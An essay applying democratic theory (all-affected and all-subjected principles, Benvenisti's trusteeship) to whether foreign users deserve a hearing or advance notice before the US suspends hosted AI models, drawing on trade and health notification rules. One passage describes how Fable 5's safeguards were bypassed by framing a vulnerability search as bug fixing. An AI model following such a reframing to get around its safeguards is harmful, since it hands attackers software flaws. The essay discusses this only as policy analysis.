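In a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Goodin asked who should take part in a decision, and he restates his answer in *Democratically Binding* (2011). Including everyone whom a decision will affect is circular, because nobody can list the participants until the decision is made, and the participants are supposed to make it. For example, a Dutch hospital loses a tool if a government suspends a model, but loses nothing if the government does not act. Listing everyone affected by any of the options under consideration does not quite solve this, because whoever wrote the options has already determined who counts.

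Goodin would give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. For almost every decision, that means almost everyone alive, and he accepts "an absolutely universal franchise worldwide" as the result. He is not worried about including too many people, because he expects those with nothing at stake to vote at random and leave the outcome unchanged. This assumes that people vote only on their interests, but someone with no stake in American AI policy may still have strong feelings about America. Goodin concedes that non-random votes from people with no stake would be a concern. He also grants that a world electorate may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about strangers.

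*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* treats Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one and concludes that the principle can therefore no longer set the boundaries of a democratic electorate, which was its original purpose. This seems right as an objection to giving foreigners votes. If everyone belongs in every electorate, the principle gives a hospital in Lisbon that has just lost its software no stronger claim to inclusion than anyone else.

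The objection is much weaker against a claim to be heard. A vote needs a closed list of voters before it starts, but an official who wants to know whom a suspension would hurt can begin with the obvious people and let others come forward. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence in many ways short of voting, such as speaking at a council or a United Nations meeting, or joining a union that bargains for them. Requiring decision makers to review the effects on outsiders also gives those outsiders some influence, though of a weaker kind. The principle could also serve more modestly as a "tripwire" that prompts an investigation when a decision hurts people who had no influence over it, though the investigation may show that the real wrong was something else.

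*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* objects that arguments for global democracy do not fully explain what is wrong with being affected. When a baker retires, her regular customers are affected, perhaps badly if hers was the only bakery in the village, yet nobody thinks they should have had a vote on her retirement. An effect on someone's interests is therefore not enough by itself to give them a say in a decision.

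Several defenders of the principle have tried to say what, beyond being affected, gives someone a right to be heard. In Fung and Gray's account of the debate, Mark Warren limits the principle to especially important interests in self-development and self-determination. Sean Gray focuses instead on power, particularly in relationships that let one party dominate another. If Gray is right, a foreign customer's complaint does not depend on how much the customer lost during eighteen days without Fable 5. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose restrictions, and customers abroad are subject to that power even while the model is running. Many governments' stated objections in June were closer to this complaint than to one about lost working hours.

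### Being subject to a state's coercion

Many democratic theorists would narrow the first premise further. Under the all-subjected principle, they hold that a state owes a say to the people it coerces, meaning those it forces or threatens, but not to people it merely affects. The principle normally limits the vote to a country's residents, but the political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that it applies to foreigners as well.

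Abizadeh starts from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of personal autonomy. On this account, an autonomous person needs the mental capacity to form plans, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always invades independence, even when it leaves a person's capacities intact and her options adequate. Abizadeh's example is a slave whose enlightened master has left her plenty of good options. She has no wish to leave him, but she is subject to his will because she is under threat of a beating if she tries.

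Abizadeh argues that a state must justify its coercion to the people it coerces. For a democrat, this means that those people must be able to take part, as free and equal persons, in making the rules; a justification they could accept in theory is not enough. Border controls subject foreigners to force and threats of force, so foreigners have a claim to take part in deciding how a border is run, or at least in deciding whether to leave it to the citizens inside. Abizadeh says he does not reject the all-affected principle, but he leaves it aside because he can reach his conclusion from a narrower premise that fewer people will dispute.

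In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), the political theorist David Miller distinguishes coercing people from preventing them from doing something. A state coerces people when it makes them do a particular thing. If it only stops them from doing one thing and leaves them other worthwhile options, it restricts their freedom but need not undermine their autonomy, and it owes them no democratic say. Miller makes an exception for prevention that leaves people with too few good options.

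Miller argues mostly from everyday examples, which Abizadeh answers in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). In one, Jane tells Peter that she will not come to dinner if he picks a certain Thai restaurant. Miller's point is that she has ruled something out for Peter but left his autonomy intact. Abizadeh agrees, but only because Jane has not threatened force. If she had credibly threatened to kill Peter for going there, nearly everyone would call it coercion, however many other restaurants the town had. In another example, a householder keeps out an obnoxious neighbour and owes him no democratic justification. Abizadeh replies that the householder is relying on trespass law, and that the neighbour has a claim to a say in making that law but not to a debate each time someone applies it.

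Abizadeh's argument is stronger than Miller's, at least where force is involved. Laws against murder and theft only prevent people from doing things, so if prevention needed no democratic justification, most criminal law wouldn't need it either. But a narrower reply than Miller's may succeed. According to *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, coercion requires democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. Tourists, for example, must obey the traffic laws of the country they visit, but few object to having no vote there.

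### Whether withdrawing a service is coercion

The Commerce Department plainly coerced Anthropic in June by threatening it with penalties. A user in Lisbon opened the app and found the model missing, but nobody had threatened her, and no police officer stood ready to stop her.

Abizadeh defines a threat as coercive if the person making it announces a harm to deter someone, the target believes the threat, and the harm involves physical force against the target. The user in Lisbon received no such threat. Abizadeh leaves open whether a state can also coerce people by removing an option in advance without using force, and a government that has a server switched off deliberately removes an option. But if that were coercion, it would be hard to explain why any refusal to supply something was not coercion too. Miller's view rules out coercion more easily, because the user was prevented from using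 one model and had others to choose from.

Some people came closer to qualifying for a say under the all-subjected principle. Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States live under American law, and most cannot vote there. A rule that made foreigners liable to prosecution for borrowing an American colleague's login would coerce users abroad directly. Such rules are becoming more common in other fields. In a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin observes that states have long claimed the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for piracy or for counterfeiting their currency, and now often do so for planning terrorism. He concludes that the all-subjected principle would also give a great many foreigners a vote, at least on those laws.

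Coercion, though, gives the ordinary foreign user of a hosted model no claim to a say. There are two reasons to doubt that it is the only possible ground for one. If it were, a government could avoid owing foreign users anything by addressing its order to the company. It would also owe them nothing when it allowed the release of a dangerous model, since that coerces no one, even though people abroad may suffer far more from that decision than from a suspension. Abizadeh says that he limited his argument to coercion for reasons of method, and that other kinds of political power need justifying too.

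### A duty to weigh and to hear

Eyal Benvenisti, an international lawyer at Tel Aviv University, defends a position between giving affected people abroad a vote and giving them no say. He writes in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013) that sovereignty used to be like owning a large estate, but today is more like "owning a small apartment in one densely packed high-rise", with two hundred families and no other building to move to. He argues that a state should therefore act as a trustee for everyone its policies may affect, as well as for its own people.

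Benvenisti (2013), an article summary in *AJIL Symposium*, gives three grounds for hearing people affected by another country's decisions. First, peoples cannot govern their own lives if governments elsewhere decide much of what happens to them. Second, all individuals have equal moral worth, so a government has to justify treating foreigners differently. Third, the earth belongs to everyone, so each state owes the others an explanation for its exclusive use of a part of it. The third ground applies poorly to AI, because a model is something a company built, not a share of a common inheritance. The first two do not depend on what the resource is.

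The duties that Benvenisti derives are deliberately limited. When a state makes and carries out policy, it must take foreigners' interests into account and give those affected a voice in the process. It must accommodate their interests where it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe perhaps even where it loses something. It may still put its own citizens first. These duties hold whether or not other states do the same, though a state may consider a lack of reciprocity when it decides.

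Commerce could have met all of these duties in June and still suspended both models. Officials would have had to find out what ENISA and Britain's AI Security Institute were doing with them and what a shutdown would interrupt, and then explain why the danger mattered more. The duty to accommodate would have added little. Lutnick could have put ENISA on his list of organisations approved to resume using Mythos 5, but that would have required vetting a foreign agency, which officials could call a cost. Since hardly anything in security policy is free, Benvenisti's position is mostly the duty to listen.

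American law already has one template for such a duty. Opinio Juris' *Eyal Benvenisti’s World Is Already Here (Even in the United States)* (2013) compares the duty with the environmental impact statement, in which the federal government analyses the environmental consequences of its plans. The commentator who made the comparison had first thought, on reading Benvenisti, that this would never happen in the United States. A similar statement about a frontier model might list the main foreign users, the substitutes open to them and the dangers they would face if the model stayed available, and an official could draft a rough version in an afternoon.

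A right to be heard can be empty without a share of power, because an official who has already decided can collect a hundred submissions and change nothing. Macdonald's *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy* treats the all-affected principle as a rule for distributing political power, as distinct from an ethical rule about what powerful people should consider. By that standard, Benvenisti offers foreigners too little, since one government still holds all the power after the hearing. Benvenisti's answer comes from administrative law, where long experience has persuaded many lawyers that participation and accountability lead to better-informed and fairer decisions. That depends on how officials behave, so it will be truer of some than of others.

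Another worry is that the trusteeship idea once served to justify paternalism toward conquered peoples and reinforced their exploitation, as Tel Aviv University's account of it acknowledges. Benvenisti replies that his version gives no state a right to intervene in another's affairs and instead lets foreigners be heard in the powerful state's own decision-making. The hearing is therefore essential to his theory, because American officials who withheld a model from users worldwide for their own good, without consulting any of them, would be acting as trustees in the old, paternalistic sense.

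International law has moved slightly in Benvenisti's direction. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" when discussing what is owed to future generations. In *Trustees of Humanity*, Benvenisti (2026) reads the opinion as supporting his theory in several respects. The opinion supports a duty towards foreign users of AI only by analogy, because the court was considering greenhouse gases.

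### The view that a government answers to its own citizens

Many officials would reject all of this. A commission settling claims between France and Venezuela wrote in 1905 that a government's "first duty was to itself", which Benvenisti cites as an example of the older view. Voters can dismiss a president who lets criminals take down the power grid, but not a Portuguese minister whose advice delayed the order that would have prevented the attack. Security decisions are also often urgent and often depend on secret information, which is unlikely to stay secret if a government shares its reasons with fifty others.

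The best-known philosophical support for drawing a line at the border is Thomas Nagel's *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). Nagel holds that everyone owes everyone else humanitarian duties, such as relieving extreme suffering and respecting basic rights. He argues that social and economic justice, which demands much more, including some degree of equality, holds only among people who share a state. Fellow citizens are forced to obey the same laws and are also supposed to have made those laws together, so they can demand a justification from one another that outsiders cannot. In a reply, *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel sum up the consequence of this view as the claim that there can be no global justice without a global state.

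Nagel was writing about wealth and opportunity, so applying his view to the safety of AI models takes a further step. If that step is sound, a Danish firm cannot complain that Americans got Mythos 5 back first, because access to a useful product is the kind of advantage that citizens may share among themselves. But even on a strict reading, his view includes minimum humanitarian duties that protect foreigners in the gravest cases. Those duties would apply if a suspension put patients' lives at risk, or if a government knowingly allowed the release of a model that would help someone poison a city abroad.

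One can accept that a government answers to its citizens without accepting that only citizens matter. A delivery driver answers to her employer, and pedestrians cannot dismiss her, but she must still take care not to hit them. The comparison also gives the state-centred view some support, because she owes pedestrians care but does not have to consult them about her route. A duty of care becomes a duty to listen only if officials cannot take care of people abroad without asking them what is at stake. That is mostly true for a new AI model, though mostly false for road safety, where the dangers to pedestrians are well known. In June, Commerce could hardly have known from Washington which foreign organisations were using the models, or for what.

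Goodin offers another argument against letting borders decide who gets a say. He thinks neighbours once had good reason to govern themselves together and leave others out, because people who live close to one another deal with one another more often, more deeply and over a wider range of matters. But distance was only ever a proxy for those dealings, and it has become a poor one. He suggests letting foreigners who are strongly affected by just a few of a state's laws vote on laws of that kind alone, much as federations divide subjects between levels of government. Few governments would agree to this for national security. Still, his point about distance is hard to dispute for a hosted model, which works the same way in Nairobi as in San Francisco and stops working in both at the same moment.

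Secrecy and speed are better objections than accountability, but they apply only to some ways of giving people a say. If an order is urgent, there may be no time for a hearing tonight, but officials may still be able to hold one next week while the order is in force. They can also listen to the people affected even if secrecy prevents them from explaining their evidence.

### Four cases

**A foreign hospital that depends on the model.** Suppose a hospital in Porto uses a hosted American model to sort incoming scans by urgency, and loses access overnight when the model is suspended. No hospital is known to have been harmed in June, but the case is realistic. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) lists healthcare among the sectors whose regulators will ask about dependence on a single foreign provider.

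The law firm also notes that most contracts with AI providers allow suspension to comply with regulation. The hospital therefore had no right to uninterrupted service, but people can be harmed by losing something they had no right to keep. Suppose a village has drawn water for years from a neighbour's spring, with permission and without payment. The owner may be entitled to close the spring, but if he does so without asking who will go thirsty, the villagers have a complaint about how he treated them. Likewise, the hospital cannot demand the service back or claim compensation without an entitlement to it, but it has a claim to be heard because of what it stands to lose.

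The weight of that claim depends partly on the hospital's own conduct. If it could have kept a cheap backup and did not, officials may fairly discount its complaint. They should be slower to discount the interests of its patients, who did not choose the software.

A country could suffer an attack made possible by a model it never had access to. For example, a poor country might have few people who can afford frontier models and rely on one old computer system to run its electricity supply. A rich country's government might then allow the release of a model that makes such systems easy to attack. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) argues that many developing countries are among the most exposed to biological and cyber risks from AI, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure has weak defences. Ryan is responding to a proposal by Anthropic's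 Dario Amodei for democracies to coordinate AI regulation among themselves, and complains that the developing world appears in it only as a recipient of benefits.

This country has a stronger claim than the hospital in Porto. It bears the risk without the benefit, it never agreed to a contract, and its losses could be permanent. The all-affected principle supports its claim, and so does Benvenisti's duty, which covers people whom a policy might affect. Nagel's humanitarian minimum probably does too, if the danger is grave and foreseeable. Only the coercion view gives the country no claim, which counts against treating coercion as the sole test.

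The country with the old power system would also use its say to ask for more restriction, the opposite of what Porto would ask for. Hearing foreigners would therefore not always push a government towards leaving models on, even though most of the complaints in June came from people who wanted a model back.

Now suppose Anthropic itself had withdrawn Fable 5 because it cost too much to run. The hospital would lose the same tool on the same evening. If its claim to be heard rests only on being affected, it should have the same claim against the company, and some theorists accept this. Dahl's formulation of the principle covers only governments, but Fung and Gray report that most contributors to their volume extend it to bodies such as companies and charities. Carol Gould's chapter in *Taming Economic Power* (2024) applies it to labour rights under economic globalisation.

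Most people will feel that the company owes the hospital something, perhaps reasonable notice, but that it may close a loss-making product without holding hearings in Portugal. This is partly because the hospital can switch to a competitor. A government can remove that option by giving the same order to every developer in its territory. It also claims to act for the public good, which raises the question of which public it means. The difference between companies and governments shrinks as competitors become fewer. If only one company in the world makes a model that a hospital can use, its commercial decisions begin to resemble a government's, and the case for making it listen grows stronger.

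Users in hostile states, such as a translator in Tehran or a cancer researcher in Shanghai, have the same kind of interest in a good model as their counterparts in Porto. The all-affected principle does not allow officials to ignore them because of what their governments do, and the duties Benvenisti describes do not depend on whether other states reciprocate. But if the US government held a consultation on whether to restrict a model that finds software flaws, a hostile government could use the consultation to learn which flaws worried US officials, and would argue for giving its hackers access to the model.

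Officials can consider the interests of people in another country without giving that country's government a say. For example, they can ask what a restriction would do to Iranian translators without consulting the Iranian state. They may well conclude that the danger outweighs the loss, since they have no good way to serve the translators without also serving Iranian military units. Abizadeh would find such consideration insufficient because the translators would not take part in the decision. But it may be the most that anyone can offer these users while their government remains a threat.

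### Whether a larger stake earns a larger say

The hospital, the country with the old power system and a student who liked Fable 5's jokes do not seem to deserve the same hearing. Fung and Gray think the more natural reading of the all-affected principle gives people influence in proportion to their stake, though it is harder to put into practice. They note that ordinary institutions already approximate this. A school's parent-teacher association, for example, is usually open to that school's parents and teachers but not to the whole town. Angell and Huseby go further in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, arguing that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how far that decision affects her interests. Someone's vote could then count for a great deal in a decision about a medical model and for almost nothing in the next one, about a coding tool.

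Abizadeh reaches a similar conclusion by starting from coercion. He gives the weakest right to participate to foreigners who would gain little from crossing a border. Those for whom entry is a valuable option have a stronger right, and those who need entry to have a decent range of options have a stronger one still. Citizens perhaps have the strongest. Applied to a model instead of a border, this ranking gives the student a weak right to participate and the hospital one of the strongest.

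Measuring stakes is the hard part. People exaggerate what they stand to lose, and if officials in the deciding country do the measuring, they can shrink the claims they find inconvenient. Abizadeh argues that nobody can legitimately decide which options matter to people without asking them, so at least a first hearing has to come before any weighting. Giving more influence to those who depend more on a model also creates a perverse incentive, since a ministry that let its hospitals rely on one American model would have more say than one that spent money on alternatives. Officials could correct for this by estimating what each ministry would lose if it had taken reasonable precautions, as an insurer might.

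Unequal weight is easier to justify in a hearing than in an election. An official can spend a day with the hospital association and ten minutes on the student's email without insulting anyone, but giving some people half a vote would be insulting. Goodin keeps to one vote each because citizens already vote equally on laws that affect them very unequally.

### Who may speak for users

Hundreds of millions of people cannot each address the Commerce Department, so someone has to speak for most of them. Goodin discusses this problem in the case of children and future generations, who cannot vote and need guardians. A good guardian must know what those people need and be willing to act on it even when their interests differ from the guardian's.

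Governments are the usual candidates to speak for affected users. They have diplomats, staff with security clearances, and some experience balancing competing interests, such as those of hospitals and banks. It is less certain that they will want to, because a ministry that funds domestic models may be pleased to lose an American competitor. That conflict of interest does not always stop a government from acting. Britain had announced a £500 million fund for its own AI industry, according to Mishcon de Reya, and still reportedly lobbied for an exemption in June. The conflict is sharper under an authoritarian government, which may not want to defend journalists who use a foreign model to get around its censors.

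Employers know more than foreign ministries about how a shutdown disrupts daily work. A hospital's head of radiology, for example, can say how many scans will be delayed. But employers speak for their organisations. A firm whose products depend on a model will want it back even if the danger falls mainly on others, and nurses may have a lower opinion of the software than the managers who bought it. No employer in the discussion represents people who never used the model and are only exposed to attacks made with it.

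Some campaigners want users and other members of the public to speak for themselves. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global public consultation, run mainly online because other methods would be too slow. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI governance will lack legitimacy unless the people affected by AI meaningfully help shape it, and helped make that case to the United Nations dialogue planned for July 2026. These methods suit general rules, such as how dangerous a model must be before a government may suspend it, but they are of little use when an order will take effect within hours. In that time, officials can realistically telephone only other governments and perhaps a few large users. Whether those calls serve anyone else affected depends on whether the people who answer consulted them beforehand.

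## Warning affected users and governments in advance

An official with only a few hours before an order takes effect cannot hold a hearing, but she can send a warning. Advance notice is easier for a government than consultation because it does not have to wait for replies or take them into account, but notice also does less for the people affected. A hospital that learns on Monday that it will lose access to a model on Thursday can prepare, but it cannot influence the decision.

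### Who receives a warning, and what it contains

Officials have to tell the developer first, because it will switch the model off. The developer needs details such as which behaviour worries officials and what change would satisfy them. Customers need less detail, but they need more time to prepare. A bank doesn't have to know how someone got past a safeguard, but it must know whether to plan for two days or two months without the model, so the expected length of the suspension may be the most useful information in the message. Foreign governments also need at least an outline of the reasons. If officials have found that a model can break into common software, other countries will want to protect their networks whether or not they lose access to the model. A public announcement reaches everyone else, including people who use the model through another company's product and have no account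 with the developer.

A government can rarely warn customers itself, because it does not know who most of them are. The developer has to pass the warning on, so an order that forbade the developer to discuss it would keep the warning from reaching them. In June there was no time to warn customers. Mishcon de Reya describes a withdrawal "at a few hours' notice, with no transition period", and only Anthropic received that notice.

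A transition or wind-down period lets existing users keep access long enough to finish work they have already begun, while everyone else is cut off. Suppose an insurer is halfway through moving its records to a new system with the help of an AI agent. Three days' notice may not leave enough time to finish, but a wind-down would let the insurer complete the move, even if the order came without warning and shut out new customers the same night. The US Treasury often does something similar with sanctions, by licensing companies to complete existing business within a few weeks.

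A provider can run a wind-down only if it can tell its customers apart. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, but it could sort them by organisation, which is how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arranged the exemptions of 26 June. But a wind-down extends access for existing customers, and one of them may be the security concern. Officials who suspected a Mythos partner of ties to China would not have wanted to give it two more weeks of access.

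### The harm that a warning avoids

The argument for advance notice is that it gives people time to avoid some of the harm of suddenly losing access to a model, and places little burden on the government making the decision.

There is reasonable evidence that suddenly losing access to an AI model is disruptive. Birchall (2026), in *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'*, writes that European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off systems they used daily "with no warning and no appeal". Anthropic alone reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers. While Fable 5 was still offline, the law firm Steptoe wrote that the main problem was continuity, because a team that standardises on one model may lose it for an indefinite period. Both described firms' fears about a future cutoff more than their actual losses. Fable 5 had been public for three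 days, and a firm that had built its work around a model for a year would have much more to lose.

It is less certain how much a warning would help. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that European firms have no ready alternative to the American models. If so, they will not find one in 72 hours. They can still use that time to save their instructions and test results, finish urgent jobs, tell their customers and schedule extra weekend staff. For most users, the first day of warning probably helps more than the tenth. A bank that must vet any new supplier is an exception, because three days would be of little use to it but thirty might be enough.

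### Whether a warning is cheap

The claim that warning has few downsides is the weak part of the argument. Officials suspend a model because they think it is dangerous, but it keeps running during the notice period. A criminal who had planned to try the model later would try it before the suspension. By announcing that they will withdraw a model for security reasons, officials may also reveal that it has a weakness to look for.

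A rival laboratory could also use the notice period for distillation, training its own model on the affected model's answers, and a closing date would give it a reason to hurry. This risk seems smaller than the others, at least for short periods, because providers can detect and slow such copying. Fable 5 automatically throttled itself when someone seemed to be using it to build a "student model", according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But a month's notice would give a laboratory more time to spread its questions across many accounts.

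Governments can reduce these risks by choosing whom to tell. They might warn other governments in confidence and tell the public only when the order takes effect. A ministry could then move its own work to another model and put its network defenders on alert. But a firm in Milan would gain nothing unless its government could pass the warning on, which would make a leak more likely. Confidential notice is therefore a good way to protect countries from a danger, but it does little to protect businesses from an interruption.

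Officials can also leave out the technical detail. A message that access to a certain model will stop on Thursday evening, probably for two weeks, doesn't explain how to attack the model. It still hints that a flaw exists, though how much that helps attackers depends on the model. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch, when plenty of other people were presumably trying. A hint would help attackers more if the model had run for a year without anyone suspecting a problem.

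The most promising reply is to restrict the dangerous function at once and give notice before restricting the rest. A provider could immediately block requests to search software for flaws but keep translation and scheduling running until the end of the month. This works only if the provider can separate the functions, which would have been difficult in June. According to Steptoe's summary of Anthropic's account, the bypass got the model to read a body of code and identify its vulnerabilities by trying to fix flaws, which is close to what programmers routinely ask for. Officials also have little reason to trust a slightly stricter filter if someone has just defeated the existing one. They might prefer cruder limits, such as closing the model to new accounts, capping the number of requests or turning off its ability to run programs.

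None of these objections has much force when a government is deciding whether to allow a release. Attackers cannot rush to misuse a model they do not yet have. If other countries learned during the American government's preview of up to 30 days what kinds of attack the model makes easier, they could start repairs before attackers had it. A warning would matter most for an open-weight model, since no one can withdraw the copies later. The developer would correctly object that a warning reveals its product plans, but few plans stay secret for long in this industry.

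### An illustrative comparison

Notice is worth giving while the disruption it avoids exceeds the extra expected harm during the delay. Expected harm is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. For a notice period of *t* days, the calculation is:

net benefit = *B*(*t*) − *p* × *H* × *t*

Here *B*(*t*) is the disruption the warning avoids, *p* is the extra chance each day that someone uses the model for a serious attack, and *H* is the damage such an attack would do.

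All figures here are invented. Suppose a suspension without warning would cost users abroad €100 million. A 24-hour warning would save them €30 million of that, a 72-hour warning €60 million, and a 30-day warning €90 million. Each day of delay carries a 1% chance of an attack. The table gives the net benefit of each notice period, in millions of euros, for four sizes of attack.

| Notice | Attack costing €50 million | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |
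|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 29.5 | 20 | 10 | −70 |
| 72 hours | 58.5 | 30 | 0 | −240 |
| 30 days | 75 | −210 | −510 | −2,910 |

With these numbers, a month's notice is best for the mildest danger, three days for an attack costing €1 billion, and one day for an attack costing €2 billion. For the gravest danger, officials should give no warning. Longer notice quickly becomes less attractive because the benefit levels off while the risk keeps adding up. Extending notice from 72 hours to 30 days avoids another €30 million of disruption but adds 27 days of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if the expected harm per day is below about €1.1 million.

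The same calculation can account for the objections and replies. Suppose announcing the suspension doubles the daily chance of an attack to 2%, because criminals rush to use the model while they can. The best choice for the €1 billion attack then falls from 72 hours to 24. Now suppose an immediate limit on the risky function removes nine tenths of the original risk. The best choice then becomes 72 hours, even for the €10 billion attack.

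Delaying the suspension adds almost no extra danger if attackers could do the same damage with another model that stays on sale. Anthropic said this was the case with the June finding, while an official said that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. So when they disagreed about whether to suspend the models, they were also disagreeing about whether there was time to warn anyone. Officials did accept a delay of some hours, since they spent part of 12 June asking Anthropic to cooperate while Fable 5 was still running.

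In a real case nobody would know *p*, and officials might estimate it badly. They will take the blame for an attack during the notice period, but hardly any for a lost week of work in Kenya, so they have a reason to guess high. A total in euros also hides who is harmed. A warning helps the model's users, but the victims of an attack may never have used it. If the possible harm includes deaths, a government might reasonably refuse to give notice even when the total favours it.

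### Notice in trade and in public health

Governments already warn one another about domestic measures in other fields. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers mandatory rules on product characteristics, such as a safety requirement for refrigerators. Its Article 2.9 applies when a planned rule may significantly affect other members' trade and does not follow an international standard. The government must then publish an early notice, tell the other members which products the rule covers and why, and allow reasonable time for written comments. It must do this while it can still amend the rule, and it must take the comments into account.

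The treaty gives no number of days, but the committee that oversees it recommends at least 60 days for comments, then normally six months between a rule's publication and its entry into force, according to a WTO guide to commenting. The government freezes the adoption process during those 60 days, as the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* explains. The six months do not apply if waiting that long would defeat the rule's purpose, according to NIST, the American standards agency that also houses the government's AI testing centre.

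Under Article 2.10, a government facing an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security may skip any of these steps if it finds that necessary. But once it adopts the rule, it must immediately notify the other members, describe the urgent problem and let them comment.

This system works on a large scale. Business and Maritime West Africa reports that members sent a record 5,206 notifications in 2025, and that Burundi, Kenya and Uganda were among the ten most frequent senders. Evidently, a country can meet a duty to notify without a rich country's bureaucracy.

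The treaty would not have helped anyone in June, however. Annex 1 excludes services, and a hosted model is a service. Lutnick's letter also set no product characteristics, since it only told one company that it needed a licence. The treaty mainly protects exporters who want to enter another country's market, whereas foreign users of Fable 5 were cut off by the exporting country. The treaty's preamble also says that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security interests, which Washington would surely have cited.

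Public health rules require faster notice. The International Health Regulations are binding rules on outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, and WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the amended text. Under Article 6, a country must report an event that may become an international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, along with any health measure taken in response. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks about it, the country has 24 hours under Article 10 to reply and provide the information it has.

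A separate deadline covers restrictions. A country may go further than WHO recommends, for example by stopping flights, but Article 43 requires it to tell WHO within 48 hours if the measure significantly interferes with international traffic. The notice must include the public health rationale and scientific evidence (Resolve to Save Lives, *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, 2026). As under the WTO's emergency rule, the country may give notice after it acts. The legal article *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (2020) explains that countries may use their sovereignty to take such measures only if they comply with Article 43.

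Like the trade rules, the health regulations do not cover AI models. They define goods as tangible products and "international traffic" as the movement of people, cargo and the like across borders. They also exclude security measures from the definition of a health measure. If someone used a model to design a virus, the affected country would have to report the outbreak, but the country that had allowed the model's release would not have to report the model under these regulations.

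Unlike the trade system, the health system has a 24-hour deadline that starts with the danger, whether or not the government restricts anything. A similar rule would suit AI well. It would require a home government that learned of a serious flaw in a widely used model to warn other governments within a day, even if it planned to leave the model running. That would help the poor country with an old power system, which would benefit greatly from a warning about the threat but has no use for notice of a suspension. Article 11 also offers a way to limit leaks. WHO confidentially gives other countries the information they need to respond, and it generally may not circulate a country's own reports more widely until certain conditions are met, such as confirmed international spread.

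For AI, a government would need somewhere to send the warning. A short list of duty officers in national cybersecurity agencies might be enough at first, and governments could draw one up long before they agree on any treaty.

### Proposals for AI models since June

On 29 July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* called on the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use. Commerce would state which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company receives before an order takes effect, and how the company can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law. The proposal does not suggest how long the notice period should be.

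It is more specific about emergencies. The government would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before ordering a suspension, and send the finding to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. WHO's temporary recommendations also expire automatically, but after three months.

The proposal is for American companies and legislators and gives foreign users and governments no separate notice, but they would still benefit from it. A hospital in Porto, for example, could read the published criteria, and if a suspension came, it would know that the order would lapse in 30 days without new evidence. That is much more than anyone knew on 12 June, when the licence requirement applied until further notice. The congressional findings would help less because a committee might keep them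 secret.

Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI wants governments and companies to agree on minimum disclosure rules now and leave formal standards for later, because standards bodies work slowly. The rules would include publishing the criteria that trigger a review. She also wants frameworks that other countries can adapt, which might at least help foreign governments recognise the signs of a coming restriction. She does not specify a notice period.

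### What companies promise their customers

Customers can also ask for a promise of advance notice in their contract, since ordinary terms offer little. In a copy of one Microsoft cloud agreement, the company promises notice "when reasonable" before it suspends a service, but the clause concerns customers who break the rules. Companies do give fixed notice of other changes. In May 2026, Microsoft cut the notice it gives business customers before a new AI vendor can gain access to their data from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days*. Microsoft can easily promise this kind of notice because it decides when to bring in a vendor.

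Microsoft's European Digital Commitments go further by addressing government orders directly. In April 2025 the company promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend cloud services in Europe, in court if necessary. It also said it would store back-up copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). In September 2025 Microsoft added the promise to contest such orders to its standard data protection contract. The company has since partnered with Delos Cloud, a German provider, to keep services running in a crisis, according to *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026).

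The contractual promise covers the European Commission and European national, federal and regional government customers, but not private companies. It is a promise to challenge orders in court, and doesn't guarantee that the service will continue or that customers will be warned in advance. Directions on Microsoft, an independent analyst firm, points out that the promise holds only as far as the American courts allow. A company that sues must normally obey the order in the meantime, unless a judge pauses it. Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, and the government lifted the controls a week later with no known ruling.

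The Swiss back-up could be more useful, because European partners could run the software themselves. That may work for email and file storage, but it would be much harder for a frontier model under a licence requirement like Lutnick's, which covered re-exports and transfers as well as exports. A foreign partner that already held the weights could still need American permission to receive updates or pass the weights on, and few developers would give up control of their most valuable files. The French council warns that hosting data and computing power in France would not prevent an American cut-off either, though it might help in negotiations.

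Microsoft's promise to contest orders to stop its own cloud services may not apply when the model belongs to another company. Customers can use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform, but Anthropic processes the data and provides the service-level agreement, the contract that sets how reliable the service must be, according to Virtualization Review's *As Fable, Mythos Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026). In June the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic, and it is doubtful that Microsoft's promise required it to contest an order to a supplier.

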